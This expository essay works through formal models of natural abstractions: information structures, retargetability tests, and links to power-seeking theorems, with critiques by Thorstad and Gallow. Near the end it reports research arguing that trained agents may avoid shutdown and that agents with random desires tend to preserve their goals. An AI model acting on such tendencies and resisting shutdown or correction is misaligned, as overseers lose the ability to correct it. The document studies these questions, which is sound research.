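A person who wants soup and a person who wants a hot bath both need to know whether the boiler works. Their goals differ, but whether they can achieve them depends on the same facts. The versions of the four-step game described so far leave out this shared dependence, because a goal may reward any action in any state of the world or of the system. In October 2023, paulom added a shared world to the game, so agents with different goals can all want the same summary even when signals are scarce.

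### From actions to outcomes

The new ingredients are a set of outcomes W and a rule T, where T(w | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to outcome w. The rule is the same for every agent. It describes how the world works, whatever an agent may believe about it. A goal now assigns a utility U(w) to each outcome and can't refer to the state or the action. The value of an information structure becomes

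U(φ) = max over π of Σ p(x) · φ(m | x) · π(a | m) · T(w | x, a) · U(w)

where the sum runs over states, signals, actions and outcomes.

If every outcome reveals which state occurred and which action the agent took, this is Blackwell's setting again. If every outcome reveals the action and the state of one system, the order for goals about a system applies. The setting is new only when different actions in different states can lead to the same outcome.

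Suppose a betting shop takes bets on the weather. The agent again has two signals, and it can bet on "hot", "cold", "wet" or "dry". Every correct bet wins the same prize, so there are only two outcomes, prize and no prize. With temperature signals, the agent can win with any probability from 0 to 1, and the same is true with rain signals. If the signals separate one kind of weather from the other three, the agent can win between 1/4 and 3/4 of the time. With the crosswise division, it wins half the time whatever it does.

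So temperature and rain tie for best for every possible goal in this world. The odd goal has no counterpart here, because the shop takes no bets on the crosswise groups.

As before, the general condition for dominance depends on which outcomes are attainable. Let D(φ) be the set of probability distributions over W that an agent with φ can bring about. Then φ dominates φ′ exactly when D(φ′) is contained in D(φ). The proof is the same as for Blackwell's theorem, except that the separating surface is now in a space with one dimension for each outcome.

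Garbling is no longer part of the equivalence. A garbling of φ is still never better than φ, but φ can dominate φ′ even when φ′ is not a garbling of φ. In the betting shop, for example, temperature and rain dominate each other, though neither is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's proof relied on outcomes that include both the action and the state. A prize includes neither the bet that won it nor the weather, so two agents can win the same prizes using unrelated information. Two states may be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another, and paulom found no simple replacement for the garbling condition that covers all such cases.

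### One goal that changes its mind

Even for a single goal, which information is worth keeping can depend on how much the agent can store. In an example from paulom, the state is a square on a grid with three rows and four columns. The agent can name a row or a column. It gets 4 points for naming the right row, 5 for naming the right column, and 0 for a wrong answer.

With three signals, the agent should record the row, which gets it 4 every time. If it recorded three of the four columns instead, it would get 5 on nine of the twelve squares, an average of 3.75. Mixtures do worse. For example, if it recorded two rows and one column, it would get 5 on the three squares in the column and 4 on the six other squares in the two rows, an average of 3.25.

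With four signals, the agent should record the column and get 5 every time. Keeping the three rows and using the fourth signal for one column gives only 4.25. The row and the column are independent, so the best summary with four signals has zero mutual information with the best summary with three.

The best summary can change with capacity only within limits. Suppose an agent's best four-group and five-group summaries both divide the northern half of a map into two groups that include nothing from the south. If each summary is the only best one at its size, both must divide the north in the same way. Utility adds up across groups, so if one division of the north were better, using it in the other summary would improve that summary. This constraint doesn't apply to the rows and columns of the grid, because no part of the grid smaller than the whole is both a union of rows and a union of columns.

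### A warehouse with keys and codes

The same switch can happen to all goals at once. In paulom's example, the grid has four rows and five columns, and there are ten outcomes worth having, plus failure. In a warehouse version of this example, the ten outcomes are ten kinds of goods. Each day, one of four keys fits the lock and one of five codes works on the keypad, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. The agent tries one key or one code and names the item it wants. The right code always works, but the lock sometimes sticks, so the right key works 99% of the time. If the agent fails to get in, it gets nothing.

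Agents may rank the ten goods in any way, but to get its favourite each agent first has to get in. An agent that prefers to end up with nothing can use a wrong key on purpose. So if one summary gives a higher chance of getting in than all others of its size, it is best for every goal. The highest chances with keys alone and codes alone are:

| Signals | Keys | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75% | 20% |
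| 2 | 49.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 74.25% | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

With four signals, the best summary is the key of the day. The four keys cover all 20 combinations, and no other selection of four keys and codes covers more than 16. If a partition follows the keys but puts one combination in the wrong group, the agent can open the door on 19 of the 20 combinations, with a 99% chance on each, or about 94% of the time overall. Every agent that wants anything from the warehouse therefore prefers grouping by key to any other division into four groups.

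With five signals, the best summary is the code, because the agent then always gets in. Keeping the keys and using the extra signal for one code would raise the chance of getting in only from 99% to 99.2%.

This is strong convergence at two capacities, since any two agents with four signals agree on a summary, and so do any two with five. But the four-signal summary shares no information with the five-signal one, even if the agents want the same item from the same warehouse.

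A lock with a hundred equally likely settings, one of which jams it, would have almost the same effect as a lock that sticks at random. The series can be as long as we like. For example, if the door also had a six-position dial more reliable than the keypad, and the keypad failed once in a thousand days, all agents with six signals would switch to the dial.

### Agreement at four signals and disagreement above

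In a third example, the best summary is the same for all goals at one capacity but not at the next. The grid has 40 states, arranged in four rows and ten columns. In the warehouse version, there are again four keys, but there are no codes and the lock never sticks. Each day, one of the ten goods stands just inside the door. The agent can open the door with the right key and search the shelves for any item, which succeeds 99% of the time. Or it can open the door and reach for a particular item without looking, which always succeeds if the key is right and that item is the one by the door, and otherwise fails.

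With four signals, every agent should record the key, which lets it search for its favourite item and get it 99% of the time. With a fifth signal, an agent that wants only oranges should use it to single out one of the four kinds of day when the oranges are by the door, so that it can reach for them. An agent that wants only nails should instead single out a kind of day when the nails are there, so no division of the days into five groups is best for both agents.

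Fourteen signals are too few for agreement to return, though paulom says they are enough because the agent can then tell apart all the states that respond differently to its actions. All 40 states respond differently, since each has an action that is certain to succeed there and fails everywhere else. The agent that wants only oranges does as well as it can only if each of the four orange days has its own group. If another day shared a group with one of them, the agent would have to treat both days the same way and would do worse on at least one. The same is true for the other nine goods, so a summary that is best for all ten agents must separate all 40 states. With 14 signals, the agent can use four for the keys and ten to single out particular days. Those ten cover all four days for two of the goods and leave two signals for the other eight goods. Fourteen is the number of rows plus the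 number of columns, which may be how the mistake arose.

With the correction, disagreement lasts from 5 signals to 39 instead of from 5 to 13, and agreement returns only when the agent can record everything. But the disagreement has very little effect on success. The orange agent succeeds 99% of the time with four signals and 99.1% with eight, and more than eight don't help it. For agents that want anything from the warehouse, all the best summaries with more than four signals still record the key and differ only in what else they record.

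Of the three examples, this one most resembles a useful natural abstraction, as paulom notes. Agents converge at a capacity far below full information, and larger agents add detail without discarding what smaller ones keep. But paulom built the example to have this property, and the world of keys and codes is just as valid, so we can't infer from this example how common such worlds are. Whether the real world is more like this example or the keys and codes depends on regularities that the model takes as given.

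### When signals have a price

So far each agent has had a fixed number of signals and used them all. An agent that doesn't take the best action in some state always gains from one more signal, because it can reserve that signal for that state. This is true even when partial information looks useless. Suppose a safe opens with a five-bit password and explodes after a wrong attempt. An agent with two signals can use one for "the password is 00000" and the other for every other password. It then opens the safe one time in 32 and otherwise leaves it alone. So if extra signals have no drawback, no agent in the keys-and-codes warehouse has a reason to stop at four.

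However, each signal usually takes some memory and attention, and the fifth adds very little. Suppose an agent's favourite item is worth 1 and failure 0. The second, third and fourth signals each raise its expected utility by 0.2475, and the fifth raises it by 0.01. If each signal also carries a utility penalty between these two amounts, the agent stops at four and records the key, even if it has room for five. Agents with more at stake gain more from the fifth signal. But if their stakes differ by less than a factor of about 25, there is a single penalty at which they all stop at four. In the warehouse with goods by the door, a fifth signal adds at most 0.00025, so the stakes can differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

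Penalising larger summaries doesn't always favour the smaller one. Another of paulom's examples uses a grid with two rows and three columns. The agent gets 8 for naming the right row and 21 for naming the right column, loses 1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for passing. With only one possible signal, it should pass. With two, it should record the row and get 8 every time, because using one signal for a single column and passing on the other two columns would average only 7. With three, it should record the column and get 21.

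The third signal is therefore worth 13 and the second only 8. If each signal after the first costs c, the agent nets 0 with one signal, 8 − c with two and 21 − 2c with three. Two signals beat one only if c is below 8, and beat three only if c is above 13. Since c can't be both, no value of c makes the agent record the row, and it records either the column or nothing. Costs restore agreement in the warehouse because the returns to capacity fall sharply after the fourth signal, which doesn't happen in every world.

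### How much a larger summary keeps

The grids show that a larger agent may discard everything a smaller one keeps. A milder form of this problem arises in data compression, where a sender may first transmit a rough image and later add detail. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked when the rough and detailed versions can each be as good as possible for their length.

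An agent that is allowed more groups can't always keep its old boundaries and still have the best grouping, even when it only has to guess a single number drawn from a bell curve with the smallest average squared error. The best two groups are the negative and positive numbers. The best four have boundaries at zero and at about 0.98 standard deviations on either side, so they split the best two. The best eight have boundaries at zero and at about 0.50, 1.05 and 1.75 standard deviations on either side. None of these is at 0.98, so an agent that goes from four groups to eight has to move a boundary. The change is small, because the boundary only moves from 0.98 to 1.05 and most numbers stay on the same side of it.

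This problem goes away if the sender compresses long runs of such numbers together. In that setting, Equitz and Cover proved that refinement without waste is possible exactly when the best rough description can be produced from the best detailed one alone, possibly by adding noise. Bell-curve data always meet this condition under squared error, as do data with finitely many values when every wrong guess counts equally. But Equitz and Cover found a source with three values, the middle one rare, that fails the condition when errors count by their size.

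In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) asked the same question about a single agent whose capacity grows. The agent compresses what it observes to keep as much information as possible about one fixed target, and its capacity is a limit on mutual information instead of a number of signals. They compare the problem to teaching, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn a simplification that was best for beginners.

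They proved that the agent never has to unlearn anything in three cases: when the observation and the target follow a joint bell curve, when the observation determines the target, and when each has only two possible values. For other cases, they measured how much information the small summary contains that the large one lacks. In simple numerical examples, this was typically a tenth to a hundredth of the total information the agent processed.

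These results suggest that a complete switch, such as from keys to codes, is unusual for an agent that wants to know about one thing and gradually learns more about it. They are weaker evidence about agents with many goals. The warehouse agent doesn't care about the key or the code for its own sake, and switches because there are two separate routes to the same outcomes. In paulom's view, it is probably not hard to find conditions under which summaries of different sizes are usually related, but it isn't clear that realistic conditions would rule out unrelated ones.

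### Referring to a summary without holding it

Wentworth's example of tree DNA suggests that agents with different capacities may not need to hold the same summary to share a concept. Nobody can keep in mind the DNA sequence that trees share, but people can recognise that it exists, name it, ask how to measure it and work out what it would predict. They can refer to the summary without knowing its contents. People can also learn more about a concept they already have. When they first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they still thought of the same things in the forest as trees.

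In the warehouse, an agent with room for only four signals might still know that the door has a keypad and that some code opens it. It could understand another agent that talks about "today's code" and look the code up when needed. On this view, the number of signals limits what an agent can keep track of at one time, but not what it can think about.

The four-step game can't test this reply. The agent in the game writes its signal once and never looks at the world again, so a pointer that is the same in every state can't help it choose an action. Testing the reply would require a model in which agents can look things up, and paulom offers only vague ideas for how to build one. Some summaries may also be too complex for an agent to store even a pointer to them, or may have consequences too complicated for it to use.

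The DNA example also has the smaller mind pointing to the larger summary. Someone who wants to instruct a more capable AI system needs the reverse, since the human concept is then the smaller summary. A system that has switched from keys to codes no longer tracks the key. It may be able to learn what people mean by "the key that fits today", but its own goals give it no reason to.

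## October 2023: The retargetability test

In the warehouse with keys and codes, every agent with four signals agrees on the key because paulom built the world that way. In most worlds, some goals favour one summary and other goals favour another, so we need a way to tell which summary more goals favour. *Natural Abstraction* provides one by combining the attainable outcomes from Blackwell's theorem with the relabelled goals that Turner and Tadepalli used to study power-seeking.

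Given a probability distribution over goals, we could compare two information structures φ and φ′ in at least three ways: by how often φ is more valuable than φ′, by how often φ is the best of some fixed set of structures, or by the average value of φ. The first comparison can produce cycles, where φ beats φ′, φ′ beats φ″, and φ″ beats φ, so paulom uses the other two, which give each structure a single number.

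Ideally, the distribution would describe the agents we expect to meet, such as those a particular training process produces. Nobody knows that distribution, so paulom proves results for every *symmetric* distribution, one that gives equal weight to goals that differ only by a permitted relabelling of outcomes.

The test is whether some permitted relabelling g turns everything attainable with φ′ into something attainable with φ:

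g · D(φ′) ⊆ D(φ)

If so, φ passes the test against φ′. When g leaves every outcome in place, the test is ordinary dominance. The test is easier to pass than dominance because it also allows g to exchange some outcomes for others.

### Two colours, two shapes and four prizes

Suppose a card is red or blue and shows a circle or a square, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent sees the card, writes one of two signals, and later makes one guess based on the signal alone. If it guesses the colour correctly, it wins prize 1, 2 or 3, whichever it named. If it guesses the shape correctly, it wins prize 4. A wrong guess wins nothing, which is worth 0.

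If the signals record colour, the agent can get any of the first three prizes for certain, but it can win prize 4 only half the time, by guessing the shape blindly. If the signals record shape, it can get prize 4 for certain and any of the others half the time. It can also mix these policies or guess wrong on purpose. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of winning each prize, the attainable outcomes are all those that satisfy

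colour: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + 2p₄ ≤ 1

shape: 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄ ≤ 1

Exchanging prizes 1 and 4 turns the condition for shape into p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ ≤ 1. Any probabilities that satisfy this also satisfy the condition for colour, so colour passes the test against shape. Shape fails the test against colour because an agent with colour signals can get any of three prizes with certainty, while an agent with shape signals can get only one with certainty, however we relabel the prizes.

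Now let the prizes have utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and we can group them by the utility of prize 4:

| Utility of prize 4 | Number of goals | Value of colour | Value of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, the agent with colour signals takes the prize worth 3, because guessing the shape would bring it only 4/2 = 2 on average. In the last row, the agent with shape signals does better by ignoring them and guessing the colour, because half of 4 is more than 1. Colour signals are better for 18 of the 24 goals and shape signals for the other 6. The average values are 3.75 for colour and 2.75 for shape.

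### Why passing the test is enough

The main theorem is that if φ passes the test against φ′, the average value of φ is at least as high as that of φ′ under every symmetric distribution. The proof has two premises:

- *Monotonicity*: adding attainable outcomes never lowers the value of an information structure, because the agent can ignore the new ones.
- *Invariance*: relabelling the outcomes changes nothing if we relabel the attainable outcomes and the goal in the same way.

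Let g be the relabelling that passes the test, and let gU be the goal U after the same relabelling. By invariance, φ′ is worth as much for U as the relabelled set g · D(φ′) is for gU. That set lies inside D(φ), so by monotonicity φ is worth at least as much for gU as φ′ is for U. As U runs through an orbit, gU covers each goal in it exactly once, so the sum of values over the orbit is at least as high for φ as for φ′. A symmetric distribution gives all goals in an orbit the same weight, so the average is at least as high too.

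In the card game, the goal (1, 2, 3, 4) gives prize 4 the highest utility. Swapping prizes 1 and 4 turns this goal into (4, 2, 3, 1). Shape is worth 4 for the first goal, and colour is worth 4 for the second.

The proof uses only the two premises about expected utility, so the same conclusion holds for any other way of scoring information structures that satisfies both.

How much the theorem covers depends on which relabellings we permit. If we permit only the exchange of prizes 1 and 4, colour still passes the test. Its average value is therefore at least as high as shape's for every distribution that treats those two prizes alike, even one that strongly favours prize 2 over prize 3. Some such symmetry is necessary, because if 80% of agents want only prize 4 and 20% want only prize 1, shape is worth 0.9 on average and colour 0.6. The result also depends on counting prizes 1, 2 and 3 as three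 outcomes instead of one.

In the bare game, where each pair of a state and an action is its own outcome, we can permit relabellings that move utilities freely among the pairs. Moving a state from a larger group to a smaller one then gives a partition at least as good, provided the group sizes become more even. Suppose there are four kinds of weather and two actions, and two of the eight pairs have utility 1 while the rest have utility 0, which gives 28 possible goals. The agent can't collect both utilities if they require different actions within one group. This happens for 8 of the 28 goals if the groups have two states each, but for 10 if one has three states and the other has one. So even without any structure in the world, goals can favour some partitions over others, but only because of their group sizes.

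### Summaries that the test can't compare

The card game has five other two-group partitions, which match those of the four kinds of weather. Four of them separate one kind of card, such as red circles, from the other three. Any of these lets the agent win whichever prize it wants with probability 3/4. The last, crosswise partition groups red circles with blue squares, and with it the agent wins half the time.

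For three kinds of goals, the average values over all the arrangements are:

| The two signals separate | Utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 | One prize worth 1, others 0 | All prizes worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red from blue | 3.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| circles from squares | 2.75 | 0.625 | 1 |
| one kind of card from the other three | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the crosswise groups | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Separating one kind of card is better on average than separating the shapes if the agent wants a single prize, but worse if all prizes are equally good. So neither partition is better under every symmetric distribution.

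Colour has a higher average value than separating one kind of card for any goal that gives at least one prize a positive utility, but it doesn't pass the test. An agent that separates one kind of card can win prize 4 with probability 3/4, and so can win any other prize with that probability. No relabelling changes this. An agent with colour signals can win prize 4 only half the time. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for a higher average value, but not necessary.

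*Natural Abstraction* also gives a necessary condition. Suppose φ is at least as good as φ′ on average under every symmetric distribution. Then

⋂ g · D(φ′) ⊆ Conv( ⋃ g · D(φ) )

where the intersection and the union run over all permitted relabellings g. The left side contains the distributions over outcomes that remain attainable with φ′ under every relabelling. The right side contains everything attainable with φ under some relabelling, together with all mixtures of these.

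The published proof mistakenly swaps φ and φ′ everywhere except in its concluding inequality, but it works once this is corrected. Suppose some distribution x is on the left but not on the right. Then a separating surface gives a goal that ranks x above everything attainable with any relabelled version of φ. Since x is attainable with every relabelled version of φ′, φ′ is worth more than φ throughout that goal's orbit, which contradicts the assumption.

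This condition excludes very little. In the card game, colour and shape each guarantee at least one prize. Relabelling can turn that prize into any other, so the right side contains every certain prize and every mixture of them, whichever structure we start with. The condition therefore holds in both directions and doesn't distinguish colour from shape.

The exact condition, which paulom left for later work, follows from the dominance theorem for a shared world. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the prize labels before each game, using the permitted relabellings, and shows the agent the new labels before it chooses a policy. The value of φ in this shuffled game is its average value over the goal's orbit. So φ is at least as good as φ′ under every symmetric distribution exactly when it dominates φ′ in the shuffled game. With colour signals and shuffled labels, the agent can win any given prize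 with probability 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 7/8. It can divide this 7/8 among the prizes in any way by mixing policies. Separating one kind of card gives the agent only 3/4 to divide, so colour is better on average.

### Several copies and a stronger result

Exchanging prize 4 with prize 2 or prize 3 also turns every outcome attainable with shape into one attainable with colour. The outcomes attainable with colour therefore include three copies of those attainable with shape, one for each exchange. As Turner and Tadepalli require, no exchange disturbs the copies made by the other two.

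For such cases, *Natural Abstraction* has a stronger theorem about which structure is best in a set Φ. If D(φ) contains k copies of D(φ′), then under every symmetric distribution

P(φ is best and φ′ is not) ≥ k · P(φ′ is best and φ is not)

The set Φ must also be *closed* under the permitted relabellings. For every structure in Φ and every permitted relabelling, Φ must include a structure whose attainable outcomes are the relabelled ones. The post states this requirement for an earlier theorem about optimality and doesn't repeat it for the stronger theorem, which also depends on it.

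To see why, suppose the card game offers only three information structures: a clean colour signal, a colour signal that is wrong 1% of the time, and a shape signal that is wrong 1% of the time. What an agent can attain with the noisy colour signal contains three copies of what it can attain with the noisy shape signal. But if prize 1, 2 or 3 has the highest utility, the clean colour signal is better than the noisy one, and if prize 4 has the highest utility, the noisy shape signal is best. The noisy colour signal is therefore never best, while the noisy shape signal is best for 6 of the 24 goals. The set of structures has a clean signal for colour but none for shape, so it isn't closed.

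The theorem also leaves out the goals for which both structures are best and those for which neither is. If φ alone is best for 30% of goals, φ′ alone for 10% and both for the other 60%, the theorem's ratio is 3 to 1. But φ is best for 90% of goals and φ′ for 70%, so the overall ratio is only about 1.3 to 1. No useful bound on the overall ratio can hold for every symmetric distribution. For instance, if all outcomes have the same utility, every structure is best and the ratio is 1.

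This is why paulom restricts the comparison to goals on which the two scores differ. The general definition of this comparison puts the constant c on the wrong side. As printed, φ counts as c times better than φ′ if the average score of φ′ is at most c times that of φ. With c = 3, colour's 18 wins and shape's 6 would make each count as three times better than the other, since 6 ≤ 3 · 18 and 18 ≤ 3 · 6. The constant should multiply the score of φ′, as it does in the theorem.

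With the constant in the right place, we can chain these results together. Let A, B and C be the sets of goals for which three structures are best, and let B∖A be the goals in B but not in A. If B∖A is at least k times as large as A∖B, and C∖B is at least k times as large as B∖C, then C∖A is at least k times as large as A∖C. The post states this without a general proof, but there is a short one. When we add the two inequalities, the goals in B alone, and those in A and C but not B, appear once on the left and k times on the right. Since k is at least 1, we can remove them from both sides, which leaves the inequality between C∖A and A∖C.

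### Deriving the three-to-one ratio

The full set of partitions in the card game isn't closed either. Swapping prizes 1 and 4 in the outcomes attainable with colour gives a structure that guarantees a choice between prizes 2, 3 and 4. No two-signal structure in this game guarantees that choice, because one feature wins prizes 1, 2 and 3 while the other wins only prize 4. The theorem about the best structure therefore doesn't apply.

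We can still get the ratio of 3 to 1 from n-fold retargetability. This means that for every goal that favours one option, n suitable relabellings give n different goals that favour the other. We compare only the values of colour and shape here, so the other partitions make no difference.

Suppose shape is worth more than colour for a goal U, and let g exchange prize 4 with one of the other three. Then

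value of colour for gU ≥ value of shape for U > value of colour for U ≥ value of shape for gU

The first step uses the argument from the main theorem, and the middle step is our assumption. The last step uses that theorem's argument again, since applying the exchange twice restores the original labels. The goal gU therefore favours colour.

We also need the new goals to be different from one another. Shape is worth more only when prize 4 has the highest utility. Exchanging prize 4 with prize 1 gives a goal where prize 1 has the highest utility, and likewise for prizes 2 and 3. We can therefore tell which exchange produced a new goal by looking at which prize has the highest utility, and undo the exchange to recover the original goal. So the 6 goals that favour shape give 6 · 3 = 18 different goals that favour colour, which are all the remaining goals in the orbit.

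The definition of copies also covers cases where one structure dominates another. Everything attainable with the crosswise groups is attainable with colour without relabelling. Turner and Tadepalli note that their definition lets us count such a copy as often as we like. So for every n, at least n times as many goals favour colour as favour the crosswise groups. This can be true only if no goal favours the crosswise groups, and in fact none does.

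### Choosing information as a way of seeking power

An agent in this game first chooses an information structure φ, which by itself brings no utility, and then chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome. We can describe this as a small environment of the kind that Turner and colleagues studied. Choosing φ takes the agent to a state s(φ), from which it can reach every outcome distribution in D(φ).

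Their definition of a state's power starts from the average value of the best policy from that state. It then subtracts any reward for being in the state, over which the agent has no control, and rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit when the agent cares about the distant future:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the agent stays in its outcome forever and receives that outcome's utility at every step. Since s(φ) has no reward of its own, V is γ/(1 − γ) times U(φ), and this factor cancels the (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of power. The power of s(φ) is then the average value of φ.

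Turner and colleagues define an action as seeking more power than another if it leads to states with at least as much power on average. In the card game with utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in random order, recording colour leads to a state with power 3.75 and recording shape leads to one with power 2.75. A tendency to prefer an abstraction therefore counts as power-seeking in this sense. The theorems about relabelled goals can apply directly, although paulom sums values where the original theorems count goals.

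Power depends on the distribution over goals. If every agent wants only prize 4, recording shape gives power 1 and recording colour gives 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore relabel the whole distribution and count how many versions give each state more power. If all agents want the same single prize, there are four versions, one for each prize. Recording colour gives more power in three versions, and recording shape gives more in one.

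This link is nearly true by definition, since both theories average the best achievable value over goals. It lets researchers apply results from one theory to the other, but it isn't separate evidence that real agents will share abstractions. It also doesn't imply that learning useful concepts makes an agent dangerous. Power here means the ability to bring about many outcomes, which may or may not come at anyone else's expense.

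### What the theorems prove

The theorems prove the weak form of the hypothesis within this model. Blackwell's theorem already showed that some structures are at least as valuable as others for every goal, but only when the better structure contains everything in the worse one. The new test can also compare structures that contain different information. For example, colour and shape each carry exactly one bit about the card, and neither reveals anything about the other. Colour still tends to be more valuable across goals, because it gives the agent more control over which prize it wins.

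The theorems don't limit how many abstractions agents will use. In the card game, one of two partitions is always best, but that depends on how the game assigns prizes. Suppose a card has 1,000 independent features, each with two possible values, and guessing each feature correctly wins a different prize. Swapping two prizes then turns what agents can attain with one feature into what they can attain with another, so every feature passes the test against every other. If each agent wants a single prize and all prizes are equally popular, the agents will divide evenly among 1,000 summaries.

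To prove the strong form, we would need conditions on the world that rule out such cases, and reasons to think that the real world meets them. These conditions are hard to express in the model because it treats states, signals, actions and outcomes as sets with no internal structure. Wentworth's argument that most details don't matter far away needs a notion of distance, which the model lacks. The model also has no variables for different parts of the world and no real sequence of events in time. Its signals have no parts, so it can't represent a concept that always occupies the same place in an agent's memory.

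The model also has no general measure of how similar two abstractions are. If two agents divide 1,000 states into the same groups except for one state, they have different information structures, just as the coat and umbrella agents do. Mutual information could measure how much information two summaries share, but not which information.

The model also places no limit on computation. Suppose an agent wants to bet on chess games between perfect players. The most useful single bit about a position may be whether White wins with perfect play. For most positions, this would take far too long to compute, so a real agent has to use a cruder summary, such as which side has more pieces. Besides limited capacity, a fuller model would account for the work of computing a signal, using it, and finding a good encoder.

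Imperfect senses are easier to include. If an agent observes the world only through a noisy sensor, it can choose only among garblings of the sensor's signal. A colour-blind player in the card game, for example, might have to record shape whatever prize it wants. Agents with the same goals can therefore have different abstractions if their senses differ. The test can compare only the structures available to them.

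Finally, the value of an information structure assumes that the agent uses it perfectly. Suppose an agent uses shape signals perfectly but acts correctly on colour signals only 60% of the time. With utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, colour is now usually worth 0.6 · 4 = 2.4. That is less than the value of shape when prize 4 has utility 3, so shape becomes better for 12 of the 24 goals, and colour is no longer better for more goals than shape is.

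Turner and Tadepalli's results also hold for some agents that choose imperfectly, such as one that draws a few options at random and takes the best, or one that picks at random from the top 10%. The results for these agents require the exchanges to leave the full set of options unchanged, and the exchanges in the card game don't. But an agent that is only more likely to choose whichever of the two summaries it values more will still tend towards colour, because for each goal it favours the same summary as a perfect chooser.

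Training may rule out many of the relabelled goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses this restriction in the case of shutdown. It considers only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and examines what the agent will do in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit doesn't affect the training rewards, but it can make the agent avoid shutdown. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more states are suitable for this swap, and the larger the share of compatible goals for which it avoids shutdown.

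A similar argument for abstractions would exchange utilities only among outcomes whose values training had not fixed. In the card game, if training has fixed prize 4 as the most valuable, the argument can't use the exchanges that favour colour. The agent will then record shape, no matter how many other goals would have favoured colour.

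## 2022–2026: Which goals to count

In the card game, colour is the better summary for 18 of the 24 goals, because it secures three prizes and shape secures only one. This count assumes that each prize is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, and that four is the right number of prizes to list. Both assumptions come from using symmetric distributions, which give equal weight to goals that differ only in how the listed outcomes are labelled.

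### One mug or five

Suppose prize 4 is a mug. Mugs come in five sizes, and an agent that wins one can pick the size. If we list each size as a separate outcome, there are eight prizes instead of four. The rules haven't changed, but colour now secures three of eight prizes and shape secures five. If each agent wants a single prize, the two lists give opposite results:

| | Goals favouring colour | Goals favouring shape | Average value of colour | Average value of shape |
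|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug is one outcome | 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Each size is an outcome | 3 | 5 | 0.6875 | 0.8125 |

The ratio of 5 to 3 holds for any eight different positive utilities, because the better summary is always the one that secures the agent's favourite prize. The result of the retargetability test also reverses. Swapping the three colour prizes with three of the mug sizes turns everything attainable with colour into something attainable with shape, so shape passes the test against colour, which no longer passes against shape. With 300 sizes, 100 times as many goals would favour shape as colour.

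The reversal depends on the agent being able to pick the size. Suppose instead that the winner gets a random size and the eight prizes have utilities from 1 to 8. There are 56 ways to choose which three utilities go to the colour prizes. Colour is better in 47 of them, shape in 8, and the two tie in one. So we can't reverse the result just by pointing out that every mug has different scratches. But agents can control many small details of most real outcomes, and someone has to decide which of them to list.

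Philosophers know this problem from the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule suggests a probability of 1/2 that the next car to pass is red if the options are red and not red, but 1/4 if they are red, blue, green and any other colour. For a fixed list of outcomes, the theorems in *Natural Abstraction* hold for every symmetric distribution, so nobody has to choose among those distributions, but the theorems don't determine which list to use.

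### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar objection to the theorems about actions. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states and shutdown is only one, so most relabelled rewards favour entering a room. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there.

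A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it makes the prediction depend on how agents evaluate states, which we can't learn by counting goals. The defender could instead accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the threat by offering their agents a Dreamland full of harmless activities, such as counting sheep.

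The dilemma also applies to information structures. If agents hardly care about the size of a mug, we shouldn't count the sizes separately. If they do care, a shopkeeper can change which summary most agents prefer by stocking more sizes. That result may be reasonable, since information with many different uses is plausibly more valuable than information with one. But we need to know which differences matter to agents before we can count the uses.

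Thorstad also questions whether claims about "most goals" apply to any particular agent. An agent acts on the goal it has, and relabelled versions of that goal matter only if its designers or its environment could easily have given it one of them instead. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of relabelling the moral values of these acts favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

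This criticism also applies to abstractions, although the other goals are at least relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis because it is about a population of agents. Some of Thorstad's other objections do not apply, because they concern the step from an agent wanting more options to an agent permanently disempowering humanity, and the hypothesis does not depend on that step.

### Randomly chosen desires

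In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He assumes that every outcome has the same expected utility, that utilities are as likely to fall a given amount above this value as below it, and that the utility of one outcome reveals nothing about the utilities of the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts do.

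Agents may still choose some summaries more often than others, because an agent that picks a summary also has to pick a policy. In the original card game, four plans guarantee a prize. Three of them begin by recording colour and one by recording shape. Any two of the four plans are equally likely to be the better one, but an agent that wants a single prize begins with colour in three cases out of four.

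Gallow finds the same effect in choices that come in stages. Suppose an agent sees one prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow also finds that, besides keeping choices open, agents with random desires tend to leave less to chance and, in many cases, to preserve their current desires. He finds no general tendency to seek resources, better technology or survival. An agent with random desires that is repeatedly offered Russian roulette may well play rather than take a safe option that ends the game, because each round it survives gives it another choice.

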